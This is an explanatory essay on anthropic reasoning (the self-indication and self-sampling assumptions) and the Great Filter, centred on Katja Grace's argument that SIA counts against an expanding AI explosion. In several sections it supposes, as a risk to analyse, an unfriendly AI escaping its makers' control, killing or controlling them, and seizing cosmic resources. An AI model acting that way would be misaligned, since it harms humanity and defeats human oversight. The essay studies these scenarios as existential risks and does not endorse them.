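# Katja Grace's argument that SIA counts against an AI explosion

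## What is the self-indication assumption, and why does it predict doom?

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers share your situation, in proportion to how many there are. It belongs to anthropic reasoning, the study of evidence subject to a selection effect, since nobody can observe a universe in which they never existed. In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) combined SIA with the fact that space looks empty and concluded that something will probably stop humanity before it spreads through the universe. A corollary is that whatever stops humanity cannot be an AI that itself spreads through space. Both the argument and the corollary start from the Great Filter.

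### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it extremely rare for a star to give rise to a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. In 2010, he reasoned that astronomers could see more than 10^20 stars that were billions of years old, and none had produced a visible interstellar civilisation. He therefore put the chance that a given star does so within billions of years at no more than about 1 in 10^20.

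Many steps lead from dead matter to a colonised galaxy. Life has to begin, intelligence has to evolve, and a technological civilisation has to last long enough to send out ships. The filter might be one nearly impossible step or several hard ones. The past filter consists of the steps before humanity's present stage, and the future filter consists of the steps after it.

Because the chances of successive steps multiply, it is natural to measure the filter on a logarithmic scale, in factors of ten. Hanson's filter contains at least twenty of them. Even if only a tenth of it (two factors of ten) still lies ahead, a civilisation like ours has less than a 1% chance of expanding. If half lies ahead, the chance is below one in ten billion.

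"Doom" is a slightly loose word for this, because a civilisation that survived for ever but never let its members leave would also fail to expand. Hanson argued that such restraint would have to be almost perfectly reliable, since one successful colonist could be enough to start an expansion.

### Two rules for reasoning from existence

The main rival of SIA is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. The reference class is the set of observers you might count yourself among, such as all humans or all intelligent beings.

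The two rules give different answers in a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss, which the physicist Olum (2000) describes in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. The occupants know the set-up but cannot see one another.

Under SSA, an occupant who has not yet looked at her room number should think heads and tails equally likely, since there would be observers either way. If she then finds that she is in room 7, she should become 99% confident of heads, because she was certain to get a number no higher than ten on heads but had only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so on tails.

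Under SIA, she should instead be 99% confident of tails before looking, because tails makes a hundred times as many people. Finding herself in room 7 then brings her back to even odds. That seems reasonable, because ten people end up in the first ten rooms however the coin lands.

SSA also has trouble with its reference class. Olum imagines that on tails God fills the other 990 rooms with chimpanzees. If chimpanzees belong to the class, a human in room 7 should again be 99% confident of heads; if they don't, she should say 50%. Her view of a coin toss now depends on how she classifies chimpanzees. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows why this difficulty disappears once SIA joins the calculation. SSA weights a hypothesis by the fraction of the class that is in your situation, and SIA multiplies that by the size of the class:

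(observers in your situation ÷ class size) × class size = observers in your situation

The class size cancels, provided the class is broad enough to include everyone who might be you.

### The older doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie used the reasoning of SSA to argue that humanity will probably end soon. In Olum's version, about 60 billion humans have lived so far. Suppose the total will be 200 billion if humanity dies out early, or 200 trillion if it lasts. A random human is a thousand times more likely to be the 60-billionth in the short history than in the long one. Someone who had put the chance of an early end at 5% should therefore raise it to about 98%.

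SIA removes this shift entirely. The long history contains a thousand times as many people, so under SIA, existing at all makes it a thousand times more likely. The two factors cancel, and the estimate returns to 5%. This was a large part of SIA's appeal to people who disliked the Carter–Leslie conclusion.

### How SIA brings doom back

Grace argues that SIA, the supposed cure for the doomsday argument, gives a new reason to expect doom. In *SIA doomsday* she draws three possible worlds, each with three planets and three stages of development, with humanity at the middle stage. In every world only one planet reaches the last stage, to represent a small chance of expansion. The worlds differ only in where the other two planets drop out.

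| Where the filter lies | Planets reaching stage 1 | Planets reaching stage 2 (ours) | Planets reaching stage 3 | Probability before SIA | Probability after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Between life and intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Between intelligence and expansion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

The three worlds start out equally likely. Grace first weights each by its total population, which gives odds of 3:5:7. She then accounts for our being at the middle stage, which changes the odds to 1:1:3, because five planets across the three worlds reach intelligence and three of them are in the world where the filter is still to come.

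The effect is modest with only three planets per world, but it grows with the number of planets. If each world has a million planets, of which one still expands, the odds become 1:1:1,000,000.

SIA cancels the Carter–Leslie doomsday argument but not Grace's. In the Carter–Leslie case, exactly one person is the 60-billionth human whether the future is short or long, so the number of people in your situation is the same on both hypotheses. In Grace's case that number differs, because many civilisations reach our stage if the filter is late and few do if it is early.

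A two-stage model makes the size of the shift clearer. Let p_develops be the chance that a star yields a human-stage civilisation, meaning one at about our level of technology that has not spread and sees no one else. Let p_expands be the chance that such a civilisation later expands. The sky looks empty, so the product of the two must be tiny, and we can set it at 10^-10 for illustration.

Now suppose we have no idea how the product divides up. A log-uniform prior expresses this ignorance by giving every factor of ten the same probability. If p_develops is somewhere between 10^-10 and 1, there are ten such ranges, and each gets 10%. SIA then multiplies the probability of each value by the number of human-stage civilisations it implies, which is proportional to p_develops. The probability that p_develops is between 0.1 and 1 rises from 10% to 90%. The next range down gets 9%, and the one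 below that 0.9%.

Since the product is fixed, a high p_develops means a low p_expands. Applying SIA lowers humanity's average chance of expanding in this model from about 4% to about two in a billion, without any new evidence about nuclear weapons or pandemics.

Civilisations can be only so common, because we would notice if there were many near us. Neal had already modelled this limit in 2006. In his model, the probability that someone like you exists is greatest when the expected number of species that would have colonised Earth, or made themselves known to us, is about one. The favoured universe therefore has roughly as many civilisations as it can without our having noticed them.

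Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reach a similar result from a different model, in which some civilisations expand across many galaxies. In their notation, q is the fraction of human-stage civilisations that go on to expand. Given very wide uncertainty about how often human-stage civilisations appear, applying SIA means dividing the prior probability of each value of q by q itself. Someone who gives equal prior probability to q = 50% and q = 0.5%, and none to other values, should end up 99% confident that q is 0.5%.

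Olson and Ord find that the mathematics does not single out the comforting explanation for the low value, that all civilisations prefer to stay at home. If a civilisation must survive and then choose to expand, the same division applies to each probability separately, so estimates of survival fall too. This holds for every independent obstacle that all civilisations must face. Actually starting to expand would restore our original estimate of q, but by then it would be too late to use the warning.

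### Two early objections

Stuart Armstrong (2010), in *SIA won't doom you*, first accepted Grace's argument and then decided it was incomplete. His main worry was the choice of prior. He set up two early-filter worlds and two late-filter worlds, all equally likely. In each pair, one world has twice as many human-stage civilisations as the other. SIA raises the probability of each fuller world from 1/4 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of each of the other two to 1/6, so the total probability of a late filter stays at 1/2.

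Grace replied in the comments that Armstrong had got this result by making some early-filter worlds larger. For a world of any given size, she argued, SIA still moves probability towards a late filter. This seems right, and it is hard to see why worlds with early filters should have more planets. Armstrong also pointed out that SIA bears directly only on civilisations that exist around now. If they all reached our stage at about the same time, the sky could be empty even without a filter. That is possible, but only if civilisations became common very recently on a cosmic timescale. Armstrong still expected a fuller analysis to show a small increase in the chance of doom.

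The LessWrong post *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* disputes how the argument counts the places you could be. You know a great deal about Earth, including its history, its chemistry and its distance from the sun, and no alien on another planet in the observable universe could have those experiences. So there is exactly one place nearby where you could be, and the number of human-level alien civilisations should make no difference.

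The objection's author later withdrew it. It compared "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth", so it assumed your existence on Earth, which was what needed explaining. Suppose there are four planets, and that you will exist if life arises on Earth. The chance that you exist is 1/4 if an early filter leaves life on only one of the four, and 1 if a late filter allows life on all of them. Your existence therefore favours the late filter by four to one, even though nobody else could have been you.

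### Does the result need SIA?

Grace's honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), applies SIA, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) to the same question. Under FNC, which Neal proposed, you condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. More civilisations like ours make it more likely that such a person exists, so FNC usually agrees with SIA.

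Grace found that all three rules increase the expected size of the future filter, although SSA gives different results for some parameters. At most one of the rules can be correct, but she concluded that we need not settle which, because anyone confident that one of the three is right should raise their estimate of the risk of extinction.

SSA's agreement is the weakest part of this. Grace explains in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* that SSA changes estimates only for filter steps between stages that fall at least partly inside the reference class. Her three worlds can illustrate this. If everyone at every stage belongs to the class, our stage makes up 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 of the three populations, and the probability of the late-filter world rises from 33% to about 45%. If only beings at our stage belong, the probabilities stay the same.

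Hanson had long rejected the Carter–Leslie argument and had adopted SIA, which blocks it. In response to Grace's argument, he wrote in *Very Bad News* (Hanson 2010) that he now had to "drastically increase my estimate of our existential risk", and that he was far more eager to improve refuges in which some people might survive a catastrophe. Later that year, however, he still thought it most likely that almost all of the filter lay in the past, perhaps at the origin of life.

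### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to SIA, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that it has implications most people find absurd. Suppose two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA will conclude that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. The philosopher will keep believing it despite almost any experiment against it, because the chance that the experimenters made a mistake is far greater than one in a trillion.

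How much the complaint weakens Grace's argument depends on how the competing theories differ. Neal thinks the case is unclear when they differ in the size of the universe, but he defends the SIA answer when they differ only in how densely observers fill it, which is how theories about the Great Filter differ.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) show in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that under FNC, with a log-uniform prior, a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell could conclude with 99.9% confidence that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They reject that result and add a sampling step to FNC. Her existence then rules out only universes in which observers would probably never have appeared, so existence alone no longer moves p_develops towards its highest values. But this step also leads them to accept a mild form of the Carter–Leslie doomsday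 argument, which SIA cancels.

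## Why does Grace say this doom cannot be an expanding AI?

An expanding AI could stop humanity from spreading through space, but our star would still have passed the Great Filter. Many people fear that an AI will improve very quickly, escape its makers' control and put everything within reach to its own uses. If something will probably stop humanity from spreading, AI therefore looks like an obvious candidate. But such an AI would have no reason to stop at one planet, and would go on to other stars.

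In a follow-up post later in 2010, *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace argues that SIA makes an "AI explosion" much less likely than we would otherwise think. She uses the term for an AI that leaves human control, grows rapidly in power and remakes much of the reachable universe. An expanding AI is any AI that takes over resources far beyond its home star, and an AI explosion is the extreme case.

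### The argument step by step

1. An AI explosion on Earth would carry our star past the entire Great Filter.
2. No earlier explosion has reached us. If another civilisation in our past light cone (the region from which light has had time to arrive) had produced one, it would already have remade our part of the universe, and the sky suggests that nobody has.
3. So if civilisations at our stage usually go on to produce AI explosions, very few can have reached our stage before us. The whole filter must lie in the steps behind us.
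4. Human-stage civilisations are then extremely rare, and ours may be the only one in our past light cone.
5. SIA therefore counts against the hypothesis that an explosion lies ahead.

In the last step, SIA penalises the explosion hypothesis by the same factor as the extra past filter it requires. If it requires a past filter a million times stronger than a rival hypothesis does, it implies a millionth as many civilisations like ours, so SIA divides its odds relative to that rival by a million.

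In the third step, Grace writes that if an AI explosion lies in our future, the entire filter is behind us. Strictly, the filter could still be ahead, and we could be the one civilisation in a million that gets through it. Such luck is improbable by definition, so the argument still holds, but its conclusion can only be that an AI explosion is unlikely, not impossible.

### An expanding AI is not a filter

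Part of this argument needs no anthropic reasoning. Grace returned to that part on 5 November 2010 in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, which describes two kinds of existential risk that cannot account for any of the Great Filter.

An event that destroyed the whole observable universe could not explain why earlier civilisations failed, because it would have destroyed us too. Grace's examples are the shutdown of a simulation we live in and the collapse of a "metastable" vacuum, which could happen if space is less stable than it looks.

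Other disasters could ruin most of what people care about and still lead to interstellar colonisation. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity and then colonise space better than humans would have. Grace includes in the same group uploaded minds that outgrow humanity, repressive totalitarian states and a slow erosion of values.

Hanson agreed, writing that whatever disaster lies ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis took up this remark in 2012 in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI) and pointed out a tension between two common worries. The more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should think that expanding AI is the main threat, and vice versa.

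Suppose you expect only one expansion among all the stars we can see, and you think a civilisation like ours has a 10% chance of producing an expanding AI. Then you can expect at most ten such civilisations, since more than ten would produce more than one expansion on average.

A commenter replied that, as far as he knew, everyone around the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the risk from AI, had always shared Lewis's view that unfriendly AI makes the empty sky harder to explain.

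In the November post, Grace claims only that the filter and SIA do not *raise* the probability of risks that are not filters, while in the earlier post she argues that they *lower* the probability of an AI explosion. The weaker claim may be all that follows for a natural collapse of the vacuum, since it could happen however many civilisations there are. But if each civilisation has a high chance of producing an expanding AI, an empty sky is likely only if civilisations are rare.

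### What the size of the filter shows without SIA

Grace also argues that the filter's large size is some evidence against an AI explosion, whether or not one accepts SIA. Learning that the filter is large should make us expect more of it both behind and ahead of us, but an AI explosion requires that almost none be ahead.

As a toy model, suppose the past filter and the future filter are each either weak, so that they stop almost nobody, or strong, so that they let through one in a million. A separate coin toss decides each. When we see the empty sky, we learn that at least one filter is strong. This rules out the case in which both are weak and leaves three equally likely cases. The future filter is weak in only one of them, so the probability that it is weak falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

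That shift is small, and it almost vanishes for people who already thought that civilisations were rare. If you began 99% sure that the past filter was strong and 99% sure that the future filter was weak, seeing an empty sky would lower your confidence in a weak future filter only to 98.99%.

Adding SIA to the same model makes a weak future filter much less likely. The one remaining case with a weak past filter has a million times as many civilisations at our stage as either of the others, and its future filter is strong. With the fair coins, the chance of a weak future filter drops from 1/3 to about one in a million. Even the person who was 98.99% sure of a weak future filter should now put the chance at about 1%.

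### Two worlds with ten billion stars

The next example follows the calculation through to humanity's own chance of expanding. It compares two worlds, each with ten billion stars.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a star yields a human-stage civilisation (p_develops) | 10^-10 | 10^-4 |
| Chance that such a civilisation expands (p_expands) | 1 | 10^-6 |
| Expected human-stage civilisations | 1 | 1,000,000 |
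| Expected expansions | 1 | 1 |
| Probability before SIA | 99% | 1% |
| Probability after SIA | about 0.01% | about 99.99% |

In World A, intelligent life almost never arises, but it always expands when it does. In World B, it arises fairly often but almost never expands. A given star has the same one-in-ten-billion chance of producing an expansion in both worlds, so an empty sky is not evidence for one over the other.

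The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of World A. SIA multiplies World B's side by a million, because World B contains a million times as many civilisations, making the odds 99 to 1,000,000. Humanity's chance of expanding falls from about 99% to about 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. Nearly all of that remaining chance comes from the possibility that we live in World A, with only one in a million coming from the possibility that we live in World B and still expand.

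There is a quicker way to reach the same figure. Under SIA, our chance of expanding is the expected number of expansions divided by the expected number of human-stage civilisations, averaged over the worlds we think possible:

1 ÷ (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1 in 10,000

Although World B began with a probability of only 1%, it accounts for most of the sum because it contains almost all the civilisations that might have been ours.

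A strong enough prior can still outweigh SIA. If World B started with a probability of one in a million, the two worlds would end up about equally likely. If it started at one in a billion, World A would still have a probability of about 99.9%. So someone who accepts SIA can still expect an AI explosion, but only if they were already extremely confident that civilisations like ours are rare. That much confidence is hard to justify, since nobody knows how easily life begins.

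### Friendly and unfriendly expansion

This calculation is the same whoever does the expanding. Suppose that 70% of expansions are the work of unfriendly AI, and the other 30% are the work of humans, or of AI that shares their aims. Before applying SIA, humanity has a 69.3% chance of ending in an unfriendly expansion and a 29.7% chance of a friendly one. Afterwards, the chances are about 0.007% and 0.003%. Both fall by a factor of about 9,900, so if an expansion does happen, the risk that it will be unfriendly is still 70%.

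SIA doesn't change this ratio because it weights worlds by the number of civilisations at our stage, and whether an expansion turns out well is settled only later. The ratio could change if friendly AI were more or less common in crowded worlds than in sparse ones, but Grace's argument gives no reason to expect a difference.

Her title therefore gives only half of her conclusion, which is that we are less likely to colonise space peacefully and also less likely to colonise it horribly. The same reasoning would support a post called "SIA says friendly colonisation is no great hope". The title is also too broad, because the argument does not apply to an AI that kills its makers but never expands into space.

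An expanding AI does become less likely relative to everything else that might go wrong. In the two-world example, an unfriendly expansion is about 69 times as likely as a failure to expand before SIA is applied. Afterwards, a failure to expand is about 14,000 times as likely as an unfriendly expansion. In the November post, Grace concludes that people who accept SIA should raise the priority of risks that could be filters relative to those that could not, and so should be less concerned about AI relative to other dangers. She thought the remaining risks on a list by Bostrom could all be filters. Her honours thesis also considers what the anthropic results imply for specific causes of extinction.

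### What SSA implies

People who prefer SSA cannot automatically accept this conclusion, because Grace says in the first post that under SSA, whether we should expect an AI explosion depends on the reference class. If the class includes AIs, we should strongly expect no explosion, and if it excludes them, we should strongly expect one. Both answers come from the reasoning behind the Carter–Leslie doomsday argument.

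Suppose an AI explosion would end humanity after 100 billion people had lived, then create a quadrillion AI minds. Without an explosion, humanity would last until 10 trillion people had lived. The two futures start out equally likely, and you know your place in the order of human births.

| Reference class | Size of class with an explosion | Size of class without one | Probability of an explosion after SSA |
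|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 billion | 10 trillion | about 99% |
| Humans and AIs | about 1,000 trillion | 10 trillion | about 1% |

If the reference class includes only humans, an AI explosion makes it a hundred times smaller, so your early place in it is a hundred times less surprising. But an explosion makes the class a hundred times larger if AIs count too, and it would then be strange to find yourself among the few humans at the start.

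The humans-only answer holds under narrower conditions than Grace's short statement suggests. It makes an AI explosion more likely only if the explosion ends humanity early. A friendly explosion, after which trillions more people lived, would become *less* likely, so unlike SIA, this version of SSA distinguishes good expansions from bad ones. Even the explosion that ends humanity early becomes more likely only relative to a long human future. A pandemic that ended humanity after the same 100 billion births would become more likely by the same factor, so the odds between the pandemic and the AI would not change.

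The argument in Grace's November post also depends on the reference class. She writes that SSA still raises the probability of risks that are not filters, for the usual doomsday reasons. A disaster that destroys the observable universe leaves no later observers of any kind, and she notes that SSA favors such a disaster even with a broad reference class. SSA favors an AI explosion only if the AIs it creates fall outside the class. Under SIA, the number of AI minds doesn't affect the calculation, as long as you can be sure that you are not one of them.

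### Weighting observers by the size of their minds

In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) developed the version of SSA in which AIs do count. Pereira does not cite Grace, and does not use SIA or the Great Filter.

Pereira starts with a problem about animals. If the reference class contains all conscious beings, humans are a tiny minority of it, and SSA implies that we should be surprised to be human. Bostrom had proposed a variant of SSA that samples observer-moments, or brief stretches of experience, instead of whole observers. This does not help much, because animals have most of those too. Pereira therefore weights each moment by the size of the mind that has it, so a moment of human experience counts for far more than a mouse's. Similarly, water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land because it covers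 more area, even though there are more countries than oceans.

The argument then applies this weighting to superintelligence, which Pereira defines as AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If we create one, many more will probably follow, and together they would account for most of the conscious experience that ever exists. But under the weighted rule, we should expect our own minds to be fairly typical. If superintelligences accounted for 99.9% of all experience, a random sample would land on a human mind at most once in a thousand tries. So superintelligences probably do not account for most experience, and we will probably not create one.

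Pereira considers two ways to avoid this conclusion. The first is that future computers might use their power to simulate minds like ours, which would make human experience common again. Pereira doubts this would be enough, since a simulation always has less computing power than the world that runs it. The second is that AIs might not be conscious, as the philosopher John Searle argued about digital computers. Pereira answers that single neurons do not understand anything either, and that Searle allowed that a machine built more like a brain could be conscious.

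A more serious weakness is the starting point. Pereira admits that nobody knows whether human experience outweighs that of all the other animals, even after the weighting. If it does not, we already know that we are unusual, so we have much less reason to rule out a future that would make us even more unusual.

Pereira's argument also concerns a different set of AIs from Grace's. It applies to a conscious superintelligence that never left the solar system, if it had enough experience, but not to an unconscious one that took over the galaxy, which is what Grace means by an AI explosion. The two arguments cannot support each other, because SIA cancels Pereira's for the same reason that it cancels the Carter–Leslie argument.

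## Does an empty sky show that AI is not dangerous?

Without SIA, an empty sky is usually weak evidence about the danger from AI. The absence of alien AIs should reassure people who expected civilisations to be common, but barely affect those who expected them to be rare. It is no evidence against an AI that kills its makers and then does not spread into space.

### A limit on two fears

Gregory Lewis's *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* describes a tension between believing in a late filter and fearing an expanding AI. If most of the filter lies ahead, almost no civilisation at our stage ever expands, so ours will almost certainly not produce an expanding AI. The tension therefore amounts to a limit on your probabilities for a late filter and an expanding AI, which can add up to little more than 100%. Someone who is 90% sure of a late filter can give an expanding AI a chance of about 10%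 at most.

Someone who thinks the filter is early can still think AI is very dangerous. Lewis conceded this with an example in which a planet has one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superhuman AI. The sky would be empty, and AI would still be the main thing to worry about. Even so, he thought the absence of visible AIs should substantially reduce the share of existential risk we attribute to AI.

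How much an empty sky counts against dangerous AI depends partly on biology. Some of Lewis's readers leaned towards a late filter because life appeared early in Earth's history, which suggests that it starts easily. Others replied that complex cells seem to have arisen only once, about halfway through the planet's habitable lifetime. Bostrom has written that he hopes probes find no life on Mars, because fossils there would suggest that the early steps are easy and the hard ones lie ahead. By Lewis's reasoning, those fossils would also be mild evidence against expanding AI.

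Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in a comment that people there had always agreed with Lewis. He suspected that some critics assumed people who fear AI must endorse any argument that makes it look more threatening, and concluded that refuting such an argument would also refute those people. He hoped that civilisations were rare for some reason nobody had yet found.

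One reader argued that if the filter is late and AI cannot explain it, some unidentified danger must be much more likely than an AI disaster. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, called the late filter "a big assumption, both uncertain and decisive if made". Another reader suggested that AI could be a second filter, which civilisations would face after passing an earlier one. Shulman replied that the reader was confusing a disaster for humans with something that stops Earth from colonising the galaxy.

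### How much the sky changes the odds

The LessWrong post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011) argues from the empty sky that unfriendly AI is probably not the most dangerous risk we face. If life on Earth is nothing special, the argument goes, even one other technological civilisation in the observable universe should have left traces we could see. Nobody has seen any such traces, including any sign of AIs using up the stars.

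That conclusion depends heavily on the opening "if". A commenter on the post showed how much by giving rough probabilities to four possibilities. Intelligence might be common and visible; be common but invisible, perhaps because self-copying probes force everyone to hide or because interstellar dust destroys spacecraft; arise often but destroy itself; or be rare.

| Possibility | Before looking | After seeing an empty sky | After adding SIA |
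|---|---|---|---|
| Common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | about 50% |
| Common but self-destroying | 5% | 6.25% | about 50% |
| Rare | 70% | 87.5% | about 0% |

The empty sky rules out the first possibility, and the other three grow in proportion to fill the gap. Self-destruction gains just over one percentage point. SIA has a far larger effect, all but eliminating the possibility that intelligence is rare. (The commenter set aside the possibility that we live in a simulation, which SIA also favours.)

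We can add expanding AI to the example. Suppose civilisations have a 50% chance of ending in an expanding AI if they are common and visible, or if they are rare, and no chance if they are one of the other two kinds. Before you look at the sky, the risk is half of 90%, or 45%. Afterwards it is half of 87.5%, or about 44%. Seeing no alien AIs lowers the risk by about one percentage point.

The result depends on the prior. Someone who puts self-destruction at 65% and rarity at only 10%, and keeps the other probabilities the same, starts with a 15% risk of an expanding AI. Seeing an empty sky lowers this to about 6%. The shift is larger because this person expected to see neighbours if civilisations were able to expand at all.

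One reason to prefer the first kind of prior is that our uncertainty about life's origin spans many more factors of ten than our uncertainty about war. As a commenter on Lewis's post pointed out, it would not be very surprising if fewer than one planet in 10^100 evolved intelligent life, since nobody knows how hard the necessary steps are. It would be much more surprising if so small a fraction of civilisations avoided destroying themselves. Without SIA, we should therefore attribute most of the filter's strength to the early steps.

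### Evidence for two dangers that exclude each other

Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, uses Bayesian models to study a case where we have convincing evidence for both a late filter and a dangerous expanding AI. The two risks are anti-correlated, since at most one of them can be real. Miller finds that humanity should perhaps be more optimistic with convincing evidence for both risks than for only one.

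Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose at most one of the two dangers is real, with a 10% chance for each and an 80% chance that neither is. Researchers' methods have a 90% chance of being sound, in which case they find convincing evidence for a danger exactly when it is real. Otherwise their methods are worthless, and a separate coin toss for each danger decides whether they find convincing evidence for it.

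If they find evidence for only one danger, the chance that we face one of the two rises from 20% to about 83%. But if they find evidence for both, their methods must be worthless, because sound methods could never produce that result. The chance that we face a danger then falls back to 20%.

This depends on the two findings sharing a source of error. Suppose instead that each finding is ten times more likely if its danger is real, regardless of the other finding. Evidence for one danger then raises the total risk from 20% to about 58%, and adding evidence for the other raises it further, to about 71%.

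The real case looks closer to this second version. People judge the danger from AI mainly by studying AI systems and their incentives, while the argument for a late filter comes from astronomy, biology and anthropic reasoning. A mistake about SIA would not show that computer scientists were wrong about AI. And the danger from AI and the danger from a late filter exclude each other only if the AI expands.

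### An AI that stays at home

Grace ruled out only AI that spreads, which leaves a gap in her argument. An AI could kill its makers, or control them forever, without leaving its own star. The sky would look just as empty as if a pandemic had killed them, so a non-expanding AI can be part of the future filter. SIA makes such an AI *more* likely, as it does any other obstacle that could stop nearly every civilization at our stage. Hanson's remarks are consistent with this, since he excluded only an AI powerful enough to leave a visible mark on the universe.

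People disagree about how many AIs would stay at home, and the 2011 post's author thought that most would. The usual example of a dangerous AI is one that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Its designers would have to be skilled enough to build something that could take over the universe, yet forget to give it any limits on time, space or energy.

Lewis's readers argued over a more elaborate case, an AI ordered to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the sun lasts. It might stimulate everyone's brain into constant pleasure, blow up the sun and shut itself down. But if it tried to make success as certain as possible, and could launch probes with few resources, it would also send them out to check that the sun was gone and that no aliens could restore it. Matter and energy help with almost any goal, so designers would have to penalise an AI for gathering them.

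Another reader replied that this applies only to goals that need more energy and can't be fully met by achieving something small and limited. If an AI's goal requires humans, and its rules forbid it from creating new ones, it has nothing left to do once the existing humans are dead.

Both sides could be right about some AIs, with some expanding and others staying at home, and AI would then not be the whole filter. Suppose a million civilisations build AIs that destroy them, and 99.9% of those AIs stay at home. The other thousand would expand, and we would probably have seen at least one. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, makes a similar objection to most proposed filters. He argues that a filter must work with almost no exceptions, which makes nuclear war and global warming poor candidates. He allows that unfriendly AI might fit in theory, but finds it hard to believe that almost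 every advanced civilisation would be destroyed that way.

A danger can be far too weak to explain the filter and still be very bad for us. If non-expanding AIs killed nine out of every ten civilisations, they would account for only one of the filter's twenty or more factors of ten. Astronomers could not detect this by looking at the sky, but we would face a 90% chance of extinction. An empty sky therefore gives no reassurance to anyone who fears what AI might do to Earth rather than to the galaxy.

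### Two papers that name AI as the filter

In the discussion of Lewis's post, a commenter asked who had seriously claimed that AI was the Great Filter, and the reader who had brought up the claim could not name anyone. A third commenter named the futurist George Dvorsky and cited a line in Wikipedia's article on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. Two academics have since defended the idea at length. Whether their accounts work depends first on whether the AI they describe expands.

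Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, argues largely by elimination that AI is the leading candidate for the filter. Bailey thinks natural disasters are too rare and climate change is too slow, and discounts nuclear weapons because they are hard to make and humanity has already survived their invention. That leaves technologies that are difficult to control, including AI.

Bailey, however, describes an AI that expands. He relies on Bostrom's thesis that intelligent agents with very different goals will all tend to seek resources and power, and he suggests that an alien AI might now be moving through the cosmos, destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves. Such an AI could explain why other civilisations are missing, but not why nobody can see its own expansion. If it is hiding, it must be passing up most of the resources that, on Bailey's account, it would tend to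 seek.

Bailey also dismisses the early filter too quickly. He argues that a rare origin of life would violate the Copernican principle, that we should treat Earth as a typical planet of its kind. But every observer lives on a planet where life began, however few such planets there are, so finding ourselves on one is not evidence that they are common unless we assume something like SIA.

The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed a filter that avoids the problem of visibility. In a 2024 article in The Conversation about his paper in *Acta Astronautica*, he suggested that AI develops much faster than a civilisation can settle other planets. Nations might hand military power to competing AI systems, which could then destroy both the civilisation and themselves, leaving nothing to expand into space.

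Garrett estimates that a technological civilisation might typically last less than 100 years. He bases this on the time between about 1960, when humans could first send and receive interstellar signals, and 2040, when he expects superintelligence. With this figure, optimistic versions of the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the Milky Way can communicate, give only a handful at any one time. It would then be no surprise that radio searches have found none.

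That explains a lack of signals better than it explains a lack of colonists. If five civilisations exist at a time and each lasts 100 years, a new one appears every 20 years on average. Over five billion years, that makes 250 million civilisations in our galaxy alone. Any one that expanded could have left works that stayed visible long after it died out. So Garrett's filter has to stop every one of them, and every war between AIs has to end with no surviving AI that goes on to expand. His scenario is a real possibility for Earth, but it is hard to believe that it happens every time.

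### What to do about a filter ahead

In November 2010, Hanson went through Bostrom's list of existential risks to see which could be part of a future filter. The risks he kept were slowly spreading "grey goo" (self-copying machines that consume their surroundings), engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian state that ends growth, and unfriendly aliens. All of them seemed unlikely to him. Extrapolating from past wars and pandemics, he thought one was not very likely to kill half of humanity, and much less likely to kill everybody. He concluded that either the entire filter was in the past or some danger, whether or not it was on the list, was far worse than it looked.

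A future filter might have to do more than kill every human. Hanson noted that human-level intelligence appeared soon after human-sized brains did, so other primates or mammals might evolve it again.

Hanson advised building more and better refuges. Most of the disasters on his list are not intelligent, so they could not hunt for survivors in a deep shelter. He made exceptions for aliens, who could dig people out, and for a totalitarian world state, which refuges would do little to prevent. His list does not include a non-expanding AI, but a refuge would be poor protection against one because, like aliens, it could dig people out.

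Shulman thought that most plans of this kind would fail if the filter is late. In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), he compares the situation to a story from philosophy in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to meet him. If almost every civilisation at our stage fails, then the strategies those civilisations commonly try have already failed, so adopting a strategy is strong evidence that it does not work.

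If one civilisation in a million expands and half of all civilisations build refuges, a civilisation with refuges has at most a two-in-a-million chance of expanding. A strategy could offer a 10% chance only if no more than one civilisation in 100,000 adopted it. Garrett's remedies, regulating AI and settling other planets quickly, are obvious enough that many civilisations would presumably have tried them.

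Shulman allowed that a strategy could still improve our chances, though we would remain almost certain to fail. It could help much more if a fluke had made it available to us and to almost no other civilisation. Knowing about the Great Filter is not such a strategy, because many other civilisations would work that out too.

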